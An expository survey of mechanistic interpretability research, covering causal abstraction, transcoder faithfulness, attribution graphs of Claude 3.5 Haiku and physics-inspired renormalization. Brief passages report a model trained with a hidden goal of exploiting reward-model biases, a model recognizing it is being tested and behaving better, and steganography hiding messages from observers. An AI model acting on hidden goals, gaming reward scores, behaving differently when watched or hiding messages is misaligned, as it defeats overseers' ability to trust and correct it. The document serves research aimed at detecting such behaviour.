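The most flexible maps achieved perfect alignment in untrained models with random weights, at every model size. These models couldn't do the task, so they couldn't have been using the algorithm. The maps had enough capacity to supply the missing computation. The 410-million-weight model started to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, but its alignment was nearly perfect from the start. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the activation space, alignment improved along with the model's performance.

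### Which maps should count?

One response is to allow only linear maps, which restores the difference between a trained model and a random one in the Pythia experiment. But a linear map may miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly. Researchers have found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, although Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represents one of an algorithm's variables this way.

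Linear maps can mislead too. Sutter and colleagues found that interventions through a linear map sometimes had higher accuracy than the network itself, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its experiments, maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

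Generalization is a better test. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with one set of names. The maps worked well on new sentences with those names but failed on sentences with different names, a problem that an ordinary split between training and test data would not have exposed. Researchers therefore have to hold out inputs that the algorithm should handle easily but a lookup table can't, such as sentences with new names.

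The complexity of these maps also counts against them. If a map needs eight layers of its own to find a one-step algorithm, most of the explanation is in the map. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't settle every case, though. When Méloux and colleagues kept only the sparsest circuits, several candidates remained, and they doubted that one extra neuron was a good enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

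Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even when only a very complicated map connects the two, because the map identifies interventions that control the network as the algorithm predicts. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar issue decades ago, objecting that on loose definitions of computation, almost any physical system performs almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues respond that a claim about implementation can be true without explaining anything. We almost always want an explanation to tell us what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a map tailored to a fixed list of inputs and outputs doesn't help with that.

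Geiger and colleagues keep the definition simple but accept Sutter and colleagues' practical point that a perfect score for interchange interventions doesn't establish that an algorithm explains a network unless the researcher also limits the map and tests it on new kinds of input. Geiger and colleagues don't propose one limit for all cases, and they expect the right one to differ between tasks and between brains and artificial networks.

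### The dead salmon test

The result from untrained models also suggests routinely checking an analysis by running it on a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard statistics, they found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

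The paper reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights. On 300 film reviews, an uncorrected analysis found activations that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe did better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests removes such chance correlations. The probe's result is harder to correct for because random activations still carry information about the words in a review, so its accuracy can be well above chance even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

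The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with chance. If training made no difference, the probability that the trained network would score higher than each of 20 random networks would be 1 in 21, or just under 5 per cent. The perfect alignment in Pythia is not evidence by this standard, since the random models scored just as well. Narrower comparisons, such as randomizing one block of layers, help to show whether a result depends on what that block learned.

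A random baseline can't choose between 85 circuits in the same trained network. For this problem, the paper proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, with a stated purpose and a margin of error. The researcher first specifies which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its mistakes. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = average over q of D(a(q), e(q))

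where q is a question such as "what happens to the output if this neuron is set to zero?", a(q) is the network's actual answer, e(q) is the answer the explanation gives, and D measures the difference. If several explanations share the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them instead of picking one.

The paper distinguishes two reasons for such ties. Sometimes the data are too weak to distinguish between explanations, and restricting the kinds of explanation allowed helps. In other cases, the network really contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour, as GPT-2 does with its backup name movers, and the main remedy is to use more varied interventions. Adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer every question correctly, just as one patch to Q rules out one of the two interpretations of the XOR network.

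These recommendations are sensible, and most take little compute, since a random network needs no training. But they don't guarantee a unique answer. In one small example in the paper, two minimal explanations are mirror images, so researchers couldn't reasonably choose between them on grounds of simplicity. The framework also leaves the choice of questions to researchers, who could pick ones that favour a particular explanation. According to the paper, they must at least state their choice so that readers can judge it.

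### A transcoder that memorizes

Even when a method finds only one explanation, that explanation can reproduce the network's outputs but get the mechanism wrong. Olah (2025) built an example of this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* for transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation using features that are rarely active. Researchers use transcoders to trace circuits in large language models, so this kind of error would also affect explanations of those models.

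The layer in Olah's example computes the absolute value of each of its inputs separately:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

When most inputs were zero and the rest took random values between −1 and 1, the transcoder learned almost exactly these two features for each input. Olah then added one repeated example, p, in which the first three inputs were 1 and all the others were 0. Even when p made up only 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature:

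y = p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

This feature detects p and produces the right output for it. The layer does not treat p specially, so the transcoder had memorized something that the original network had not. This happened because training rewards transcoders for having few active features, and memorizing p takes one feature instead of the three needed to follow the layer's own method.

The transcoder matches the real layer's outputs but predicts different effects from interventions. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. On p, the extra feature correctly outputs 1 in each of the first three positions. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.5, only the first output of the real layer should change, but the extra feature's output falls to 0.5 in all three positions. Someone relying on the transcoder would conclude that the three inputs work together, when the real layer processes each one separately.

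Olah's partial remedy is to train the transcoder to match the effects of small interventions on the layer as well as the layer's outputs. The Jacobian records these effects as a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Penalizing the difference between the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's removed the memorized feature but left some others slightly distorted. Olah presents the work as an informal note and doesn't expect an exact match to be desirable in a language model, because superposition would add small effects to the Jacobian that a good explanation should ignore.

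Another toy model with a known answer exposed a similar fault in cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature read from one layer can contribute directly to the outputs of several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, used a network that computes logical functions in several steps. The transcoder could replace a chain of steps with a sum of single-step shortcuts. Its outputs still matched the network's, but it left out intermediate steps, so a researcher could not have used it to find and intervene on them.

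### From tiny networks to large ones

One failure in a tiny network disproves the claim that passing a test guarantees the right mechanism, but we can't infer from it how often a wrong mechanism would pass in a language model. Méloux and colleagues found that larger networks had more competing explanations, while networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer, at least up to four gates. A language model has far more neurons and also far more to compute, so we can't extrapolate to it from the XOR counts.

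Méloux and colleagues found competing circuits in a larger network they had trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. But those layers were only three neurons wide, so the result mainly shows that competing circuits can still occur with realistic data.

Two 2026 papers begin to supply the missing measurements on larger models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. It also found that setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing their activations with those from other inputs, even for the same neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices researchers make when analysing a circuit. The resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable,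 so they weren't just different descriptions of the same mechanism.

Tiny models can also be used to measure exactly how mechanisms vary between networks, as distinct from non-uniqueness within one network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied 30 small recurrent networks that had all learned to track, with perfect accuracy, whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even. The researchers tested every possible set of hidden units to find the smallest one that carried the answer in more than 90 per cent of patches. This set contained two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Its size is definite for each network but cannot be inferred from the network's behaviour.

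Researchers can easily overrate a method's success in a toy network. Someone who tested Olah's transcoder only without the repeated example would have considered the method sound. Real text contains many repeated passages, so that test would have left out a condition that matters for language models.

It is more convincing to test a method on networks with known answers and then on larger ones where other evidence exists. After trying their comparison test on hand-programmed transformers, Sun and Toneva applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier circuit studies had found one mechanism in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and only 0.13 between them. If this holds up, researchers could study the 160-million-weight Pythia model and apply their findings to the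 2.8-billion-weight version. But the smaller Pythia model also looked unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 medium. Sun and Toneva suggest that the two models' name-copying heads may have something in common. Because neither model's true mechanism is known, they couldn't tell whether their test was wrong or the earlier studies had missed a similarity.

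## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers published the best-known attempt to trace computation in a commercial language model, where there is no known circuit to check the method against. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released five months earlier, and drew an attribution graph for each prompt, such as the sum 36 + 59. The graphs are very detailed, but they describe a simplified network that the researchers trained to stand in for part of Haiku, rather than Haiku itself.

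### Replacing the MLP layers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, kept the model's attention heads and replaced its MLP layers, whose neurons are often polysemantic. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to imitate the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)
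ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the vector of feature activations, and ŷ_ℓ is the approximation of the MLP's output, y_ℓ. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weight matrices E and D to minimize the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and y_ℓ, summed over layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

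The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The researchers also trained transcoders for a small 18-layer research model, on which they did much of their testing.

Cross-layer features, which write to many layers, make the graphs shorter because language models often strengthen the same signal in one layer after another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary single-layer transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer, but this hid how the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in the longer graph. If the real model does this too, the shorter graph is easier to read but gets the causal structure wrong.

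### Forcing an exact match

Ameisen and colleagues replaced the research model's MLPs with the transcoder, and the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. To avoid trivial cases, they tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The 50 per cent figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder was less accurate, with an error of 21.7 per cent in reproducing the MLP outputs, compared with 11.5 per cent for the research model. Errors also compound, because a mistake in one layer changes the input to the next.

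The substitute is wrong half the time, which makes it an unreliable guide to any particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, meaning how strongly each position attends to every other. They hold these patterns fixed, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. At every layer and position, they then add an error term, y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, which is the difference between the real MLP output and the substitute's. The result, called the local replacement model, reproduces the original model's output exactly.

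This exact match is no evidence that the transcoder approximates the MLPs well. A transcoder that always produced zeros would match exactly too, because the error terms would contain the entire output of the MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to approximating a curve near one point. The line 9 + 6(x − 3) equals x² at x = 3. At x = 3.1 it gives 9.60 instead of 9.61, but at x = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36. Similarly, the local replacement model can match Haiku perfectly on a prompt and still respond differently when someone changes an activation.

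### From millions of connections to one diagram

With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is easy to calculate. The effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w is a fixed weight for that prompt. Adding up all the effects on a feature gives its input before the threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives 2.0 from a Texas feature, 1.2 from a feature for naming capitals, and 0.3 from an error term, for a total of 3.5. If its threshold is 2, removing the Texas feature should switch it off, because the total would fall to 1.5. This prediction assumes that the error term stays at 0.3. In the real model, whatever the error term stands for might change as well, and nobody can trace where it came from.

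Even a short prompt can have millions of these connections. To decide which to keep, the researchers take the absolute value of each effect and rescale the effects so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. To find a node's total influence on the answer, they multiply the shares along each path from the node to the answer, then add the results. If Texas features supply 20 per cent of the answer's input directly and 60 per cent of the input to "say Austin" features, which in turn supply half of the answer's input, the total influence of the Texas features is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

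By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the answer. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and leaves about one connection in 500. In one graph for completing an acronym, heavier pruning lowered the completeness score, which measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for. The score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 nodes (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27 nodes.

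A researcher then groups related features by hand. For a question about Texas, the researcher might combine a feature that responds to Texas law with one that responds to another Texas topic into a single "Texas" node. The published diagrams show only the groups the researchers consider interesting. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether these diagrams are sufficient to produce the behaviour, because the diagrams leave out necessary but obvious parts, such as features indicating that an addition prompt is about mathematics.

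### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", to which Haiku answers "Austin" with 98 per cent probability. Haiku could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a similar sentence.

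In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then jointly promote "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" features. The Dallas features also connect directly to the "say Austin" features, a shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas.

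Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing Haiku's activations. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming ones. Haiku then answered with the capitals of other states, mainly Albany (34 per cent) and Sacramento (33 per cent). When they suppressed the capital-naming features, Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

For a more specific test, they collected features from similar prompts about other places. They kept the Dallas prompt but suppressed its Texas features and activated the ones from another prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the results:

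| Features activated instead of Texas | Strength | Haiku's most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

These swaps are strong evidence that Haiku represents the state separately from the city and uses that representation to choose a capital. A memorized sentence about Dallas would not produce "Constantinople". The swaps also let us answer what Woodward calls a "what if things had been different" question, and the answer holds even for replacements very different from the original example.

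The strength of the interventions suggests that the description is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the new features much more strongly for places outside the United States, which they suggest is because these features fit less naturally into a circuit for US states. They also set the Texas features to minus twice their original values instead of zero. Ameisen and colleagues explain that setting features to zero often changes the answer too little, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism. The swaps also don't show how Haiku retrieves the capital once it has the state, or how much the shortcut normally contributes.

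### Finding a mechanism nobody expected

Someone who already suspected the Texas step could have tested it with ordinary activation patching. The graphs are more useful when researchers don't know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues prompted Haiku with the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme at the end of that line.

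When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". They also tried suppressing the features for both words and activating one for "green", which changed the final word only if they intervened at the line break. The features therefore affected the line Haiku wrote next, rather than merely predicting its ending. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked the necessary features.

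The team also graphed a version of Haiku that other researchers had trained to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting supposed biases in the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. To the team's surprise, features for these biases were active in every conversation they tested, not just when a bias was relevant. When they suppressed these features, the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse about its own poem fell from 48 to 12 per cent.

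### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say even the successful cases show only a small fraction of Haiku's mechanisms. The published examples therefore show that Haiku sometimes plans ahead or reasons in two steps, but not how often it does so.

Many failures of attribution graphs come from holding attention fixed. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", most likely using induction heads. The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" promotes the later one. It leaves out why the model attended to the earlier "Sally", which is the whole mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that older methods explained this case better.

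The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended has the same problem. It shows that Haiku copied the letter next to 1945, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct answer. The researchers examined the features and found three that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions confirmed that these features affected the answer. But the researchers could only guess how the features directed the model's attention.

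On unusual text, the graph may consist mostly of error terms. This happened with a request for harmful software written in scrambled letters. Haiku refused, but nobody could trace the refusal to the words that caused it. The graphs also show only active features, so they can't easily explain why a model failed to do something. To find out why Haiku invents facts about some people, Lindsey and colleagues had to compare prompts with known and unknown names. They found that features for familiar names suppress a default tendency to decline to answer.

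A larger transcoder reproduces more of the model, but its features are also narrower. Ameisen and colleagues collected 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became less general as the transcoder grew. Using a larger transcoder to reproduce the model more accurately can therefore make the explanations harder to apply beyond one prompt.

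The transcoder also contains connections that hold for every prompt, and these could in principle describe a general mechanism. But some of the strongest connections are between features that are never active together, so these connections have no effect on normal text. The researchers could interpret the general connections for two-digit addition, where they could check every feature on all 10,000 problems, but they usually couldn't elsewhere.

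Interventions support the graphs more strongly over short distances than long ones. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the research model and its local replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but they differed much more after several layers.

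Some of the agreement is automatic because the usual intervention fixes the MLP outputs over a range of layers, which guarantees that direct effects within that range match the graph. Changes in later features and in the final answer are better tests. For these, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked the direction of the effect, and used the range of layers where the effect was largest. In one case, activating the features for unknown names did not make Haiku decline to answer, although the graph implied that it would.

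### Can a false model explain a network?

Philosophers had already debated whether one model can explain another that works differently. They mostly discussed simpler tools, such as LIME, which explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to a system's behaviour on similar inputs. Critics argue that such tools only rationalize the decision, because the system doesn't work like the simple model.

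Will Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends these tools as idealized scientific models. Scientists routinely gain understanding from models that misrepresent their targets, so Fleisher argues that these tools can provide understanding even if the two systems work differently. The same defence applies to replacing Haiku's MLPs with a transcoder. Haiku has no neuron that corresponds exactly to a transcoder feature, but the substitute could still capture a real causal pattern, such as how the answer depends on the state.

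Fleisher's defence shows that a false model can give understanding, but not which false models do. Emily Sullivan (2024) addresses this in *SIDEs*, which stands for separating idealizations from deceptive explanations. Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is no objection, but wants researchers to evaluate the distortions a method introduces. Broadly, they should ask what the explanation is for, whether its distortions serve that purpose, and whether its users can recognize its limits. Sullivan finds that leading methods for scoring the importance of inputs, and methods that explain decisions with "what if" examples, can fail as idealizations.

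The researchers use the replacement model to form hypotheses about how Haiku produced a particular token. This worked well in the Dallas case, because they could test the hypothesis on Haiku itself. The replacement model could not be used to prove that Haiku had no dangerous hidden reasoning, since Lindsey and colleagues say there is a significant chance that their method would miss such reasoning.

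Whether a distortion is acceptable also depends on the prompt. Merging seven Copenhagen features is harmless if someone only wants to know whether the model uses the concept, but not if they want to know how many steps the model takes. Fixed attention is a serious distortion for "Aunt Sally" because it removes the thing to be explained. It may be harmless for Dallas, but Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention fixed in their interventions, so such interventions can't test this. Repeating the Texas swap while letting attention change would directly relax the idealization, as Luo and Chua recommend.

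The error terms are more transparent than most idealizations because they show how much the substitute model fails to explain. But they help only readers who see them, and the simplified diagrams usually leave them out. Both technical papers discuss the limits at length. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, also warns that the method captures only a fraction of the computation. But it says that Haiku combines facts in the Dallas example "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", and doesn't mention the shortcut. By Sullivan's standard, the explanation comes closest to misleading its users here, even though the two-step mechanism is real.

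In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Andrés Páez (2024) compares very simple surrogate models, such as short lists of rules and small decision trees, to toy models in science. These surrogates let non-experts understand how an opaque system works overall. But Páez notes that a scientific toy model usually represents something in the world, while a surrogate represents another model.

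The replacement model has 30 million features, far too many for it to be a toy model in this sense. The hand-drawn diagram is much closer to one because a person can reason with its half-dozen nodes, but it covers one prompt rather than the whole system. The most detailed account of a production model's computation therefore relies on two simplifications, one to make the network traceable and another to make the trace readable. The diagram is a how-actually explanation only where interventions on Haiku confirm it.

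### From complete explanations to useful tools

Other researchers can now use the method on open models. The free software library *circuit-tracer* draws attribution graphs and lets users test them by changing features. The interpretability company Goodfire reproduced the approach in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder with 2 million features for a model with 2 billion weights would take about 210 hours on one high-end AI chip, and that training one with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion weights would take more than 3,800 hours.

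Human time is a bigger obstacle. According to Anthropic, a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. The researchers hadn't scaled the method beyond about a hundred tokens, but models can write thousands of words while reasoning about a problem.

Follow-up work has also questioned the use of a cross-layer transcoder as the substitute. Toy experiments had shown that this kind of transcoder can replace a chain of steps with shortcuts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* adds preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. At least one of two conflicting circuits must be wrong, so a researcher who draws only one graph could mistake an artifact of the transcoder for a mechanism in the model.

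A substitute may not be necessary. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that most neurons in modern language models are understandable as they are, and that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the claim and the excited reaction to it in *I Can See Everything*. Mowshowitz considers the work an important advance but warns that the 90 per cent isn't directly comparable with much lower earlier figures and doesn't mean interpretability is nearly solved.

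If Cammarata is right, researchers could trace circuits through the model's own neurons and avoid the transcoder's distortions. Ameisen and colleagues had already noted that the rest of their method works with neurons. But understanding the neurons wouldn't explain why an attention head attends to one word and not another, and a graph of neurons could still be too large to follow.

Some of the field's leading teams have stopped making complete explanation their main goal. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the disappointment behind this change. Different teams found different features in the same model, features were vaguer than their labels suggested, and in practical uses such as lie detection, the techniques generally did no better than simpler methods.

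Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Nanda (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, says the team now chooses problems that matter directly for the safety of future AI and measures progress on tasks with clear results. One motivating example came from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes recognize that it was being tested. This made its good behaviour in tests harder to trust. Researchers suppressed this awareness by steering, or adding a chosen direction to the model's activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda pointed out that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones.

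Steering provides causal knowledge because it shows how behaviour changes when one internal variable changes. It doesn't require knowing the circuit the model uses to recognize a test. But as Leo Gao argued, not knowing why a method works makes it harder to predict when it will fail. Nanda's approach at least makes some failures visible, because a method that doesn't help with the chosen task gets no credit for a persuasive diagram.

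Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Jack Lindsey, who had led the Haiku study, announced it on 3 December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team is moving away from trying to explain neural networks fully and towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Describing a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary text is proving more manageable. Anthropic already bases monitors of its production models on tools that do this.

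The team says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A written translation is easier to read than an attribution graph, but it can be wrong even when it is fluent. If a translator described the activations on the Dallas prompt as "thinking about Texas", researchers would still need an experiment like the Sacramento swap to find out whether a representation of Texas affects the answer.

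## Physics methods applied to networks, and where the analogy breaks

When physicists describe a gas, they leave out nearly all the detail about individual molecules, and they can often say how much error this causes. Some researchers hope to simplify trained networks in the same way, so that they don't have to trace every feature or rely on tools that work for unknown reasons.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of this proposal in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. They propose using renormalization, the physicists' method of rewriting a system in terms of fewer, coarser variables. This builds on posts that Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob wrote in early 2025, including Greenspan's *Is AI Physical?* and their joint *Renormalization Redux*. Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that networks are strictly renormalizable. They treat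 physics as a source of questions and expect a rich analogy, not an exact match.

### What would be coarse-grained

A researcher using the method would first choose whether to simplify the weights, activations, features or data. They would also need a scale that orders these from coarse to fine, a cutoff, and a behaviour to preserve within some margin of error. For example, they might preserve the probability that a model refuses harmful requests to within one percentage point. The method should then return a smaller set of variables, rank them by their effect on the behaviour, and limit how much everything else could affect it. Today's tools don't provide that limit. Someone using a sparse autoencoder can measure how much of the activations it fails to reconstruct, but not the largest effect the missing part could have on the behaviour.

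It is unclear what "scale" should mean in a network. Greenspan and colleagues suggest using the noise level for diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. An image's overall composition survives noise that destroys its textures. For a language model, the scale might be how long something stays constant in a text, since the topic can last for pages while the grammar changes from word to word. Settings such as width and learning rate aren't scales, because they affect what kind of network results from training, not how closely a researcher examines it.

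Researchers already vary the level of detail without knowing whether the levels they choose match those the network learned. For example, enlarging a sparse autoencoder may split a "scientist" feature into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues want such tools to stop at the finest level of detail the network learned.

The toy model of superposition led to sparse autoencoders, and they hope to repeat this with renormalization. They propose a toy model of renormalization, probably trained on artificial data with a known hierarchy, and then a general tool based on it, but they left developing both for later. In *Introducing PIRAMID* (July 2026), the organization Principles of Intelligence announced a research division for this kind of work.

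### What the mathematics covers so far

Early work compared a network's layers to steps of renormalization, because each layer seems to discard some detail. *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that this work had not produced formulas for how well a network performs on new data. The paper instead coarse-grains the outputs of a collection of trained networks and recovers known scaling laws.

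The most concrete results come from Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*. They start with an infinitely wide network and split the function it has to learn into modes. Mode k has a strength λ_k, which for many real datasets follows a power law, λ_k ∝ k^(−1−α). With P training examples and a noise level κ, the network learns a fraction of each mode equal to

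λ_k / (λ_k + κ/P)

Suppose λ_k = 1/k² and κ = 1. With 100 examples, the network learns 99 per cent of mode 1, half of mode 10 and 1 per cent of mode 100. With 10,000 examples, it learns 99 per cent of mode 10 and half of mode 100.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues then add a weak interaction between the modes, which could come from finite width or a change to the loss. Their renormalization step removes the weakest modes and adjusts the remaining settings to compensate for their removal. The interaction's effect grows as more modes are removed. But a network with more data has fewer unlearnable modes to remove, so the interaction matters less. Networks with different interactions therefore become more alike as the data increase, a form of universality. By their formulas, when α = 0.2, a thousand times more data would cut the dominant part of the loss about threefold and the most persistent correction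 tenfold.

The theory also predicts the results of interventions on training. Peraza Coppola and colleagues halved the number of examples from 1,000 to 500 and calculated how to change the noise and the interaction so that the error in each shared mode would stay the same. Their simulations matched the calculation. But they simulated the idealized theory, not a language model, and correctly predicting the error in each mode doesn't identify a circuit.

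*Renormalization Redux* mentions experiments on handwritten digits in which David Berman and others got much better predictions from a renormalized theory than from the neural tangent kernel limit. Greenspan and Vaintrob doubt that this will extend to harder tasks, because a network can learn to recognize these digits largely from simple correlations. So far, renormalization works for networks nearly linear in their weights, but nobody has used it to find the relevant features of a large language model.

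### Physical interactions are few and local

In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, Roberts (2021) explains why matter is so easy to simplify. Consider 100 variables that each take two values, like the spins in the Ising model. If any group of them could interact with its own strength, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, interaction terms. Measuring all the strengths would take about as many experiments as anyone could perform on the system, so the theory would only list results without predicting any.

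Physical theories avoid this by restricting the interactions. If only pairs can interact, the number of terms falls to 4,950. If the variables form an open chain and interact only with their neighbours, it falls to 99. If all these interactions also have the same strength, one number is enough.

Networks don't have these restrictions. In a standard layer, every neuron can take input from every neuron in the previous layer, with a different weight for each connection. Roberts replies that a simple description may still exist in terms of other variables. For example, describing how the outputs of a network with random weights are related across 100 different inputs could, in general, again take around 2¹⁰⁰ terms. But if the network is infinitely wide, the outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, which about 5,000 numbers describe completely.

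This description is too simple, because an infinitely wide network of this kind learns no new features. The leading correction for finite width adds about 3.9 million interactions, each among four outputs. Its importance depends on the ratio of depth to width, which is 0.01 for a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons. Roberts argues that this ratio is small but not zero in successful networks, so the leading correction captures the essentials of how they learn.

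The reply works better for questions about training than about a particular network. Roberts's numbers describe the spread of outputs across many networks with different random weights, whereas circuit researchers usually want to know what one network does with one prompt. In *Is AI Physical?*, Greenspan also warns that theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simplicity, for instance by treating everything as Gaussian. Greenspan and Vaintrob don't think AI systems are close enough to Gaussian for that approximation to suffice, since it represents only correlations.

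### No given distance

In a magnet, distance determines which spins interact and which ones to group together. A network has no such built-in distance. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. Researchers must therefore choose what "near" means, which could be neighbouring words in the text, similar activations, or inputs that are similar under the network's kernel. If they choose badly, their coarse description could contain so many long-range connections that it is harder to follow than the original.

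Greenspan and colleagues reply that locality depends on the choice of variables in physics too. Physicists can rewrite the Ising model at its critical point in an equivalent mathematical form, then smooth that form using only nearby variables. In terms of the original spins, the same procedure combines spins that are far apart, but its predictions don't change.

The work on wide networks shows that renormalization can be used without locality, though less precisely. In physics, an interaction normally grows or shrinks by a definite power of the change in scale, but Peraza Coppola and colleagues could find only a range. In the case they treat in most detail, with α = 0.2, doubling the coarseness multiplies the interaction's effect by between 2.6 and 5.3. They can still classify the interaction as relevant because the whole range is above 1, but they couldn't have done so if the range had included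 both growth and shrinkage.

### No guaranteed separation of scales

An engineer can calculate how water flows through a pipe without following its molecules, because no ordinary rearrangement of the molecules will reverse the flow. Small details in a network may have much larger effects. Greenspan and colleagues give the example, among others, of steganography, in which a model hides information in word choices that appear random. A researcher who averaged over those choices to study the text's topic would lose the hidden message.

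Greenspan and colleagues want a guarantee that changes to the discarded details can't alter a chosen behaviour by more than a stated amount. They accept that this won't necessarily be possible for every network. Researchers can test for it by disturbing the discarded directions and measuring the effect on the behaviour, but random disturbances may understate the worst case. For example, if each of 100 discarded directions can shift a score by 0.01, independent random shifts typically add up to about 0.1, but an adversary could line them up to total 1. A worst-case guarantee has to use the larger number. Compact proofs of small networks' accuracy have often given weak guarantees for the same reason.

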